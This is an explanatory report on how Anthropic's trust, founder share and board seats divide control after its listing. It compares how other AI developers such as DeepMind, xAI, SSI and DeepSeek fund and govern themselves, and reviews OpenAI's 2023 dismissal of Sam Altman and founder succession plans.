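This matters more at Anthropic than at most technology companies, because raising so much outside money has left its founders with small stakes. Weinberg and Pau put Dario Amodei's at about 2%, one of the smallest in recent decades for a founder who was still chief executive when the company listed. The founders also vote their personal Class A shares, and can vote them differently from the Class F share. Amodei has said that all seven own roughly equal stakes, so if they all vote the same way, their personal shares add several percentage points to the 50.1%.

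### Who fills the seven board seats

Reports of the filing differ on how many directors the trust chooses. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, based on a draft from September, reports that the trust elects four directors. Holders of Class A and Class F shares elect the other three, who were to be Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei (Anthropic's president and the chair of its board) and someone Anthropic had not yet named. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, published in November, reports that the trust elects only three directors directly. The trust also nominates a seventh, but appointing or removing that person requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

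These accounts are compatible if the seventh seat is formally a Class T seat with an extra condition. Mowshowitz also read the filing this way, calling one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the others. The trust elects a majority of the board, since nobody can take the seventh seat without its nomination. But it can freely choose only three directors. The shareholders also choose three, and Founder LLC decides whom they choose.

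Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires nominating committees to be independent of management, but it exempts companies like Anthropic, where one holder controls a majority of the board.

If the trust and the committee cannot agree on a seventh director, the seat may stay empty and the board could split three against three. Before the IPO, Anthropic's certificate let the chief executive break ties, according to loops. If that rule is still in force, an empty seat favours Amodei, and the founders can wait longer than the trust can.

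### If the trust wants a new chief executive

If the trustees decided that Dario Amodei was taking reckless risks, they could not dismiss him themselves, because only the board can. They would start by asking the directors they elected to do it. In October those directors were Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Liddell and Narasimhan also made up the board's safety and risk committee, so at least two of the three would know the subject well.

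The directors might refuse. They owe their duties to the company and its public purpose, and do not have to follow the trustees' orders. The trust could then remove all three and elect people who agreed with it. That would give it three votes out of seven, one short of the four it would need if dismissing a chief executive takes an ordinary majority.

The fourth vote would have to come from the seventh director or from someone the shareholders had elected. The trust couldn't replace the seventh director without the nominating committee's consent, and two of the shareholders' three directors are the Amodeis. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told La Nación that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority" of the board. The trust can therefore force a confrontation but can't be sure of winning. If most of the founders had also turned against Amodei, they could elect new directors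 to the shareholders' seats, and the two groups would have six votes.

A clear majority of OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, but he returned four days later after a staff revolt and pressure from investors. Most of the board members who had removed him then left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). The weekend after the dismissal, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*.

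Israel's answer looks right about a sudden dismissal by outsiders, which the seventh seat makes even harder. It is less convincing about what happened next at OpenAI, because Anthropic's employees also own valuable shares and could also threaten to leave. Google and Amazon cannot vote, but Anthropic depends on both for computing. Even if the trust found a fourth vote, it would still have to withstand pressure from employees and both companies.

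### If the founders want to change the trust's powers

Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board, so this route seems to have closed. Finally, a supermajority of stockholders (holding well above half the votes) could make a change without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this route "a kind of failsafe" to protect stockholders. They said the required majority would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful, but gave no percentages.

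The failsafe attracted most of the early criticism. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, another AI Lab Watch post, argued that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. AI Lab Watch was slightly less worried after obtaining the certificate of incorporation from Delaware. Changing the trust's rights in the certificate required approval from at least 75% of the board, as well as a stockholder vote. On a board of seven, this means six directors, so at least three of the four Class T directors would have to agree. This requirement protects the trust strongly if the trust has chosen directors who will defend it.

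The trust agreement is a separate document, which Anthropic has not published. loops examined the certificate as it stood in early October 2026 and found nothing in it that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes. loops concluded that if stockholders can act without the trustees, as the lawyers wrote, that power must come from the trust agreement.

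After the public filing in late October, Mowshowitz wrote that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Other reports make this plausible. Class E shares vote only on a limited set of matters, and Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported that employees would get tie-breaking votes on some issues. Mowshowitz adds that the Class E shares expire when the Class F share does, which suggests that Anthropic meant the two to work together. But this doesn't establish whether employees' votes count towards changing the trust's powers, or how many votes a change would take. Libnanews mentions only that separate conditions apply to amending the Class T share. The claim is best treated as one careful reader's interpretation of the filing.

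The founders' ability to override the trust would depend heavily on the thresholds. If an override took a hypothetical 75% of the general vote and the Class F share counted for its usual 50.1%, the founders would need another 24.9 percentage points, or about half of everyone else's votes. At a hypothetical 85%, they would need about 70% of everyone else's votes. They could probably win half if their own shares and their employees' shares counted, but 70% would mean persuading many outside investors that the trust should lose power.

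The same arithmetic would protect the trust from outside investors. In 2023, investors who disliked the trust could in principle have gathered a supermajority and ended it. A paper covered by Fortune (2026) in June, before anyone had reported the founders' extra votes, treated this power as the key difference between Anthropic's structure and OpenAI's. If the Class F share counts in such a vote, all the other general votes come to 49.9%, and investors cannot override the trust unless the founders join them. The trust would then depend more on the founders.

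Employees could check the founders here. Staff who have pledged the most to charity have the most Class E votes, and they may care more than most shareholders about whether Anthropic keeps its purpose. But they work for the founders, and it is hard to vote to keep a body that your boss wants to weaken.

### If the founders disagree among themselves

Each of the seven founders in Founder LLC has one vote, and a majority normally decides how the LLC votes the Class F share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them therefore control the general shareholder vote. Dario and Daniela Amodei need only two of the other five: Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 but is not a member of the LLC.

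Seven people cannot tie on a yes-or-no vote if all of them vote. They could still deadlock if one of them abstained, if a founder had left, or if the decision required more than a simple majority. In a deadlock, the Class F share's votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes, as long as there is a quorum (a minimum level of participation).

If Class A holders vote 60% against a merger and 40% for it while the founders are deadlocked, the Class F share casts 30.06 percentage points of the total vote against the merger and 20.04 for it. Adding the Class A votes gives 60% against and 40% for, as if the Class F share did not exist. The investor with 10% of the Class A votes, who normally has 4.99% of the general vote, in effect has 10%.

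The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) expresses surprise that Anthropic let the public settle its founders' disputes. The rule gives the founders a strong reason to compromise, since four who agree can decide a vote, but if they deadlock, people they do not control decide. Shareholders could therefore act against a failing management if the founders had fallen out badly enough, which qualifies the claim in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that they could do nothing. This is a poor safeguard, because the seven founders have stayed together since they left OpenAI.

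### Why Anthropic added the founder share

Anthropic confidentially filed its first draft in June 2026, and that draft gave the founders no special share. The trust could elect most of the board, and ordinary votes would have settled everything else. The Legal 500's comparison of the seven drafts shows that Anthropic added the Class F share in a later amendment. By late September, Anthropic was asking existing shareholders to approve the new structure, which resembles one at the data company Palantir.

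In the filing, Anthropic called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warned investors that its decisions might conflict with their financial interests. Investors who wanted faster growth might have objected to some of its earlier decisions. For example, it had given only limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful cyber abilities, and had chosen not to develop image and video generators so that it could use the computing power for research and safety. Anthropic also told investors that the structure could make unwanted takeovers and attempts to remove directors harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

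This is a reasonable argument for some protection. Without the founder share, public investors would have chosen three directors and could have decided other shareholder votes, such as one on a merger. They might also have gathered the supermajority needed to weaken the trust. But they could not have taken over the board, because the trust already elected most of it. So the Class F share averts a smaller danger than it would at a company without a trust.

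Critics worry more about what the founders might do. The Los Angeles Times column calls their control "designed to be impregnable" and asks what would happen if the trustees decided the founders had lost their devotion to safety. Anthropic warned investors that the founders' and the trust's interests may differ from those of other shareholders. The founders are also among the people the trust is supposed to watch, so making them stewards of the mission helps only if their judgement stays sound.

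The condition on the seventh seat reduces the trust's power to elect directors, whereas the Class F share does not by itself, since it has no vote on Class T seats. The condition mainly protects the founders from the trust. Protection from shareholders cannot explain it, because public shareholders have no say over that seat either. Anthropic could defend the condition as a precaution against a few trustees making a hasty decision about a company worth well over $1 trillion, as critics thought OpenAI's board had done in 2023. But it also leaves the trust least able to act alone when the founders are the problem, which is when its independence matters most.

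## How have other AI developers sought stability?

OpenAI and Anthropic built elaborate structures because they needed billions of dollars from investors and did not want those investors in charge. Most of their rivals have looked for stability elsewhere. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI group and xAI each belong to a larger company that pays their bills. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and China's DeepSeek tried to do without a conventional product business. Mistral, a French developer, and the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax sell AI models and shares much as other technology companies do. Their positions in late 2026 were roughly these:

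| Developer | Who pays | Who can close or redirect the work | What protects the purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Alphabet's management | Internal review, mainly by Google executives when last described in 2021 |
| Meta's AI group | Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | No special legal duty |
| xAI | SpaceX | Elon Musk | No special legal duty since May 2024 |
| SSI | Investors, above all Nvidia | Its leaders, subject to investors' unpublished rights | Its leaders' intentions |
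| DeepSeek | Its founder, his hedge fund and, since June 2026, outside investors | Its founder; a Chinese state fund has a vote | Its founder's intentions |
| Mistral | Investors and customers | Its founders and investors | Customers who want a European supplier |
| Zhipu and MiniMax | Shareholders and customers | Boards that shareholders elect | No special legal duty |

### Google DeepMind's bid for independence

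Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 for $600 million, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind’s Autonomy Bid*. DeepMind could have stayed independent, but Google offered computing power and cash. The Oxford Martin School quotes Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, as saying that Google's offer wasn't the best financially, and that DeepMind took it partly because Google promised a neutral ethics and safety board. Tallinn had no inside knowledge of the negotiations.

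According to 9to5Google's summary of a profile in The Economist's *1843* magazine, a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. Under the agreement, an ethics board would have sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built. That is a broader power over AGI than the OpenAI Foundation's current power to halt a release on safety grounds.

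But control over AGI would matter little until someone built AGI, and in the meantime Google set DeepMind's budget. The public also never learned who sat on the board, so no outsider could tell whether it was doing anything. Once the sale closed, Google owned the other party to the contract, so if Google had broken the agreement, most of the people best placed to object would have been working for Google.

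A second board, for DeepMind's health projects, did operate in public. It first met in June 2016, and its members included the editor of the medical journal The Lancet. It planned to meet four times a year and publish an annual statement. In November 2018, Google announced that it would move DeepMind's health team into a new Google division, and the board had ended by the time the move was complete.

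DeepMind's leaders meanwhile wanted a firmer legal guarantee. They argued that a single company should not control powerful AI and negotiated with Google for years. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. According to Fudzilla (2021), Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort was over and that an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. The board included Suleyman, who had moved to Google by then, and DeepMind's chief operating officer was about to join.

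Google had a reasonable case for keeping control of DeepMind. It had covered the lab's large losses since 2014, according to TechYes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, and it wanted to earn something from the research. Few listed companies would fund a lab for seven years and then hand over control of it. Still, Google's executives are not a neutral check on Google, and it isn't clear what became of the board the company promised in 2014.

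DeepMind had no special structure, so ordinary company law applied. Its 2021 accounts describe its directors' duties under section 172 of the UK Companies Act, which requires them to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders, while having regard to employees, customers, the community and the long term. DeepMind's only shareholder was its parent group, so the law gave the directors no independent purpose to defend against the group.

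In April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Hassabis became head of the combined unit, which now builds the Gemini models that Google puts into its products. The merger gave him more staff, more computing power and much more influence within Google. It also gave DeepMind stability, though of a quite different kind from what its founders had asked for. DeepMind is now far harder to close, because Google would struggle to compete in AI without it.

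### Meta changes its mind about research

Meta, then called Facebook, set up its AI research lab in 2013 under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning. The lab published most of its work and could pursue ideas with no obvious use in Meta's products.

In mid-2025, after its Llama 4 models were poorly received, Meta put its AI teams into a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Zuckerberg put Alexandr Wang in charge of it. Wang came from Scale AI, a data company in which Meta had just invested about $14 billion. Meta split the division into four groups in August and cut about 600 jobs in October, including some in LeCun's old lab. By November, LeCun was leaving to start his own company after clashing with Meta's leadership over the direction of research, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*. In 2026, Meta reportedly set up another group for applied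 AI engineering outside Wang's division.

Meta was spending more than ever on AI during these changes, but on different people and a different plan. A researcher who had joined for long-term, open-ended work could therefore lose that work even though Meta had the money to fund it. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so nobody could have made him keep the old lab as it was.

### xAI drops its public purpose

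Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. Its registered purpose was to advance scientific discovery and deepen understanding of the universe. The Decoder explained at the time that Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its public impact every year and to publish a report. There is no sign that it ever published one.

xAI gave up this status on 9 May 2024. Hardly anyone noticed for more than a year, until a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology found the filings and the broadcaster CNBC reported on them, according to a summary on Dailymotion. In May 2025 one of Musk's lawyers was still calling xAI a public benefit corporation in a court filing against OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute made the same mistake in its July 2025 comparison, so in fact only two of its seven developers had a special legal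 form. If a company's own lawyer can miss the end of its public purpose for a year, the purpose probably wasn't affecting many decisions.

xAI has not said why it made the change. The group that found the filings accuses it of using the status for publicity and then abandoning it. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* notes that Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI at the time, in which he accused OpenAI of betraying its own public purpose. xAI also announced a $6 billion funding round later that month, so its investors may have wanted an ordinary company. But Anthropic was already raising billions of dollars as a PBC, which makes it unlikely that xAI had no choice.

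xAI then merged with Musk's social network, X, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026. Musk controlled both sides of both deals. xAI now has access to the income of a rocket and satellite business and to the money from SpaceX's share offering, which is far more than it could have counted on alone. In return, it has to compete with rockets for that money, and Musk can settle the competition however he likes.

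### Safe Superintelligence: no product yet

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy started in June 2024, set out to avoid these pressures by having nothing to sell. Its founding statement, *Superintelligence is within reach*, promises "one goal and one product" and says the company's business model insulates safety and progress from short-term commercial pressures. According to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*, Sutskever told Bloomberg that SSI would do nothing else until it had built a safe superintelligence, by which he meant, roughly, a safe AI system far more capable than people.

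Investors funded this plan without seeing a product. SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a $5 billion valuation, and another $2 billion in April 2025 at $32 billion. That much money can fund a small research company for a long time if it doesn't buy too many chips. If each of SSI's roughly 50 employees cost $2 million a year (an invented figure), $3 billion would cover their pay for 30 years.

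The problem for Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is computing power. In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out to Ilya Sutskever that OpenAI reportedly spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever replied that the gap was smaller than it looked, because his rivals use much of their computing power to serve customers and split their research between many projects and product features. He also doubted that SSI needed the largest possible scale to prove that a new idea worked.

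This argument is good for early research but weaker for later stages, because an idea that works in a small model still has to be tried in a large one. In July 2026, SSI took an investment from the chipmaker Nvidia for that purpose. NVIDIA (2026) said that the deal, which includes access to its newest systems, would let SSI increase its computing power tenfold. Nvidia didn't disclose the amount, but it-daily's *Nvidia Pours Billions Into Safe Superintelligence* cites reports by Reuters and Bloomberg that put it at about $5 billion. That is more than all of SSI's earlier funding, and Nvidia will probably get much of it back when SSI buys chips.

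Sutskever had also become less sure about the plan itself. When Patel asked whether SSI still meant to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe". He still saw an advantage in staying out of the "rat race", because companies in the market face difficult trade-offs. But he said SSI might change course because superintelligence could take a long time, and because people may need to see powerful AI in use before they can understand it. He said SSI would release its system gradually even under the original plan. He had no plan yet for making money and expected the answer to "reveal itself".

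SSI still fit its original description in late 2026. By October it had released no model, product or paper, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, which gave it an 8% chance of publicly releasing or announcing anything before the end of the year. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported in August that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. The article also repeated an investor's claim that a launch was days away, which proved wrong, so its account of what investors wanted may not be reliable either. But such pressure would be unsurprising, because SSI has no sales to reassure its investors and has published nothing that would stop them from asking for sales.

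### DeepSeek outgrows its hedge fund

DeepSeek had a backer who didn't ask for a return. Liang Wenfeng started it in 2023 and funded it through High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had also founded. High-Flyer manages about $10 billion and returned 56.6% in 2025, according to Catenaa. This backing let DeepSeek turn down venture capitalists and technology companies several times. But its funding depended on High-Flyer's trading results, which can be bad for reasons unrelated to AI.

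In April 2026, DeepSeek began talks to raise at least $300 million from outsiders, at a valuation of more than $10 billion. Zhang (2026) reports in *Chinese AI star DeepSeek eyes $10 billion valuation* that the company wanted to price staff options and keep key researchers. An option lets an employee buy shares later at a price fixed in advance, and its value is hard to judge if no outsider has ever bought shares. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek reportedly launches first funding round at over $10 billion valuation* (2026) says instead that DeepSeek wanted to refill its cash reserves because developing models had become so expensive.

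A small sale would have set a price for the options. But DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in June, around 25 times the minimum it had first sought, so it probably did want the cash. The deal valued the company at more than 350 billion yuan ($52 billion), according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026). The figures became public because a listed luggage maker had invested indirectly and had to tell its shareholders.

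Liang gave up very little control of DeepSeek. He put in about 20 billion yuan himself, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. Outsiders supplied the other 30 billion or so in exchange for less than 9% of the company. Most of them joined a partnership that Liang runs instead of getting shares in DeepSeek. They have no votes and cannot sell for five years. China's state AI fund was the only outside investor to get both a direct stake and a vote.

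DeepSeek therefore no longer depends on a hedge fund for money. It soon sought a second funding round, but told prospective investors in July that it was pausing the effort, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). Sacra cites an unconfirmed Crunchbase report that DeepSeek raised a further $15.9 billion in October. DeepSeek also sells access to its models, though for far less than its American rivals charge.

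Liang told investors before the June round that he puts basic research and AGI ahead of short-term profit and plans to keep releasing open models, The Decoder reported. His promise is more credible than most because investors who have no votes and can't sell for five years have little power to make him break it, though they also have little power to hold him to it. The state fund's power is harder to assess, since the size of its vote isn't public and the Chinese government has other ways of influencing a Chinese company.

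### Mistral, Zhipu and MiniMax

Former DeepMind and Meta researchers started Mistral in Paris in 2023. It sells models and computing services, especially to European companies and governments that don't want to depend entirely on American suppliers. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for producing advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral for a stake of about 11%.

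This market gives Mistral some protection against an American takeover, even without legal restrictions. If an American technology firm bought it, many customers would lose their reason for choosing it, so its owners have a financial motive to keep it European. That motive doesn't ensure that Mistral develops AI carefully. Mistral also still works with American companies. In July 2026, Nvidia described a newly expanded partnership between Mistral and Microsoft, which runs on Nvidia's systems.

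Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and sells largely to Chinese businesses and public bodies, while MiniMax earns most of its revenue abroad, much of it from consumer apps. Both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, ten months before Anthropic's listing, and each raised between $500 million and $700 million. Both needed the money; Zhipu, for example, lost about 12 times its revenue in the first half of 2025.

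Neither company has a trust or a foundation above its board. Shareholders can sell when they lose patience, and the companies will have to keep raising money from them or from lenders for as long as they make losses. Each company's purpose has only the protection that its managers and shareholders choose to give it.

### What a rich backer is worth

A parent company mainly gives an AI lab more time to become profitable. OpenAI rebuilt its legal structure twice to satisfy investors, whereas DeepMind lost money for years and had to persuade only Google to keep funding it. Axios similarly notes that Google, Meta and Microsoft can now pay for AI out of their huge cash flows, while OpenAI may have to borrow.

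A lab that seeks stability by selling itself to a larger company gives up its independence, and can lose it very quickly. Google needed no outside permission to end DeepMind's hopes of autonomy or to merge it with Google Brain, whereas Delaware's review of OpenAI's restructuring took more than a year, and officials in two states won changes to the plan. DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power just before they sold. By the time they asked for a nonprofit-style structure, they depended on Google for nearly everything and had little to offer in return.

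A founder who funds a lab can be as patient as a parent company, perhaps more so, but the lab then depends on one person. Musk and Liang have similar freedom to decide what their labs are for. Musk dropped xAI's public purpose within about a year, while Liang turned away investors for nearly three years and then took their money mostly without giving them votes. An outsider in 2023 could hardly have predicted this from the legal documents, since xAI was the one with a public purpose in its charter.

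The independents have no single owner who can redirect them overnight, but they have much less money. Zhipu and MiniMax together raised little more than 1% of what Anthropic raised in its IPO. Axios expects that technology giants could acquire promising startups that run short of money, as Google acquired DeepMind in 2014. Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in June 2025, and SSI refused. SSI had raised $2 billion two months earlier, and it would have found the same offer much harder to refuse if it had been out of money.

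## What happens when founders leave or are removed?

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was reinstated within five days. It is the best-documented attempt by an AI developer's board to remove a founder, and it failed even though the directors had the legal right to dismiss him. Anthropic has since written rules for who will hold its votes once its founders are gone, but neither company has published a plan for who would run it.

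### Five days in November 2023

Four of the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board voted to dismiss Altman: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. The other two members were Altman himself and Greg Brockman, whom the board also removed as chair and who resigned from the company that day. The directors owed no duty to shareholders and needed nobody's permission. They told the public only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

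The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. She soon backed Altman's return, so two days later the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. The board also considered merging with Anthropic, but Dario Amodei turned the proposal down, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). All of this happened in one weekend, so the board had clearly not chosen a successor in advance.

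Many OpenAI employees held claims on the company's future profits, and investors were about to buy some of those claims at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. But an employee who resigned alone would have lost colleagues, computing power and probably a lot of money.

On 20 November Microsoft hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff. Microsoft already ran the data centres that OpenAI used and had a licence to its models, so the staff could have continued much the same work there. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever signed it three days after voting to dismiss Altman.

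If the directors had refused to give in, they would have kept full legal control of an organisation with a charter, a famous name and hardly any researchers. Toner reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. This was a defensible reading of a charter that put humanity ahead of investors, but the collapse might have done little for safety if the same people had then built the same systems at Microsoft, with no nonprofit board above them.

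TIME attributes Altman's return to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff with valuable equity. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, while D'Angelo stayed on.

### What the directors knew

Toner gave her reasons in a May 2024 podcast interview. She said the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Former directors have also testified that Altman misled them, according to Fortune.

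Sutskever testified in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of the evidence came from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked parts of it with the people involved. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge was. He also thought the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced.

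The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the new board and finished in March 2024, after dozens of interviews and a search of more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary. According to that summary, the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.

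These accounts are more compatible than the public argument about them might suggest. A board can lose trust in a chief executive because it thinks he misleads it, including about safety processes, even if no particular product is dangerous. WilmerHale answered a narrower question than whether Altman had been honest. Its most useful finding for other boards is that the directors did not expect their decision to destabilise the company, and although they had prepared a case against Altman, they had not planned for what would happen afterwards.

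It is hard to say whether better preparation would have saved the decision. If the directors had published their evidence at once, they might have persuaded some of the staff, but they would still have been asking employees to risk large sums over a disagreement most of them had never seen.

### How many founders remain

Most founders leave without such drama. Counts of founders vary because companies give out the co-founder title freely and sometimes argue about it later. For example, Anthropic left Benjamin Mann out of Founder LLC but says it is still fair to call him a co-founder, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026).

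The table gives the position in late 2026. Where it says "at most", the number is what remains after the publicly known departures.

| Developer | Co-founders | Still there | Who they are |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 11 | 2 or 3 | Altman, Brockman and probably Wojciech Zaremba, who was still there in 2025 |
| Anthropic | 7, or 8 with Mann | All | The seven members of Founder LLC, and Mann |
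| xAI | 12 | 1 | Elon Musk; the other 11 had reportedly left by the end of March 2026 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 6 | At most 3 | Mira Murati, John Schulman and Lilian Weng |
| Safe Superintelligence | 3 | At most 2 | Sutskever and Daniel Levy |

A rich competitor that can't buy a small lab can still hire its most valuable people. Meta hired Safe Superintelligence's chief executive, Daniel Gross, in mid-2025, shortly after it had reportedly tried to buy the company. Murati started Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025, after leaving OpenAI. Within a year Andrew Tulloch had left for Meta, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz had returned to OpenAI.

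A big developer can survive the departure of many of its founders. OpenAI kept growing after losing most of its founders, and xAI kept its owner and its access to money while its other founders all left. But founders who remember why a company adopted a rule, and who have enough standing to object when someone drops it, are difficult to replace with new staff who joined a successful business. That loss is harder to measure than growth or funding.

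Anthropic is the exception in the table. Some of its founders have known each other for more than a decade, according to The Straits Times. Their unity makes the company more stable today, but it also means nobody has seen how Anthropic would respond if an important founder left angry.

### OpenAI has deputies but no named successor

OpenAI Group's board, on which Altman sits, chooses the chief executive. If Altman resigned or fell ill, the other directors could appoint a successor the same day, but OpenAI has not publicly said whom they would pick.

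Brockman, the president, is an obvious candidate. Fidji Simo, another senior deputy, joined in August 2025 as CEO of Applications to run OpenAI's products and much of its business. When she went on medical leave in April 2026, Brockman took over the product teams. OpenAI can evidently move a large job from one senior person to another at short notice, at least when everyone is on good terms.

A deputy who could fill in well for a sick chief executive may be no use to a board that wants to dismiss the chief executive, because the deputy may leave too. Brockman resigned within hours of Altman's removal in 2023, and he might do so again if Altman were dismissed a second time.

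Altman has mostly talked about being replaced by an AI. He told the economist Tyler Cowen in 2025 that he would be ashamed if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive, and in February 2026 he told Forbes that his succession plan was to hand the company to an AI model. He may mean it, but Delaware law requires directors to be human, so a human board would still have to appoint the AI and decide when to remove it. The plan also doesn't cover what happens if Altman has to leave before such a model exists.

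### What ends the Anthropic founders' special vote

Anthropic's plan is much more detailed, but it is about voting power. Founder LLC's single Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, and it has no expiry date, as The Legal 500 notes. Reuters saw a draft of the filing in September 2026 and reported, in an article carried by The Straits Times, that the share starts to lose its power when two or fewer of the co-founders "or their successors" remain, with a transition period to follow.

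A founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". Five of the seven founders would have to lose membership before the sunset began, assuming nobody replaced them. If each founder had a 5% chance of leaving each year, this would take a little over 20 years on average. OpenAI's founders have left at a rate of roughly 11% a year, which would shorten the average to about nine years.

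The plan eventually disperses control, but for years until then, a shrinking group controls the same 50.1%. A majority of the members decides how to cast the share, so four people have to agree when there are seven members, three when there are five, and two when there are three. If the last three included Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings could together direct a majority of the general shareholder vote.

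The founders' voting power would drop steeply once the Class F share was gone. Anthropic's revised prospectus shows each founder with about 3.2% of the Class A shares after the listing, so two remaining founders who had kept all those shares would together have only about 6.4% of the vote. They would probably have less, because all seven founders have pledged 80% of their Anthropic equity to charity. That pledge could conflict with the rule against selling too many shares if gifts count as sales. This has hardly mattered so far, since each founder sold only about 1.4% of their holding in the offering.

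Who counts as a "successor" could matter more than any of this arithmetic. If departing founders can choose their own replacements, the number of members might never fall to two, and the share could last as long as the company. The Reuters report that KSL published suggests a narrower meaning, because it describes the share as ending once most of the co-founders are no longer involved.

There is a decent argument for tying the sunset to people rather than to a date. Anthropic justifies the founders' votes by their fitness to look after the mission, so the votes should last as long as the founders stay. *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), by the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, makes the opposing case that a founder's special insight tends to fade with time while the wish to stay in control does not. A fixed date deals with this problem even if nobody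 admits it exists. Under Anthropic's rule, founders whose judgement had deteriorated could keep the share by staying.

Anthropic at least settled the terms of its Class F share before it sold shares to the public. The founders of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tried to strengthen their control seven years after listing and ended up in court, according to The Legal 500. Anthropic's founders would risk similar lawsuits if they tried to extend the share later.

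### The board after the founders

After the Class F share is gone and Anthropic's board has split into three groups with three-year terms, shareholders will vote on only one group each year. This is called a staggered board, and many companies once used it to stop hostile takeovers.

Suppose a hostile investor buys most of the Class A shares and wants to fill the three seats that shareholders elect. If only one of those seats comes up for election each year, the investor has to win three annual elections, which takes at least two years from first to last. Shareholders cannot speed this up by removing directors without cause, because Delaware's default rule prohibits that for staggered boards. Even after winning all three elections, the investor would hold only three of the seven seats, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses the other four.

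The staggered board therefore takes over part of the Class F share's current role. It delays outsiders but does not stop them, and it does not make directors listen to shareholders in the meantime. Most large American companies have switched this century to electing all their directors every year, partly because shareholders wanted more influence over pay and strategy.

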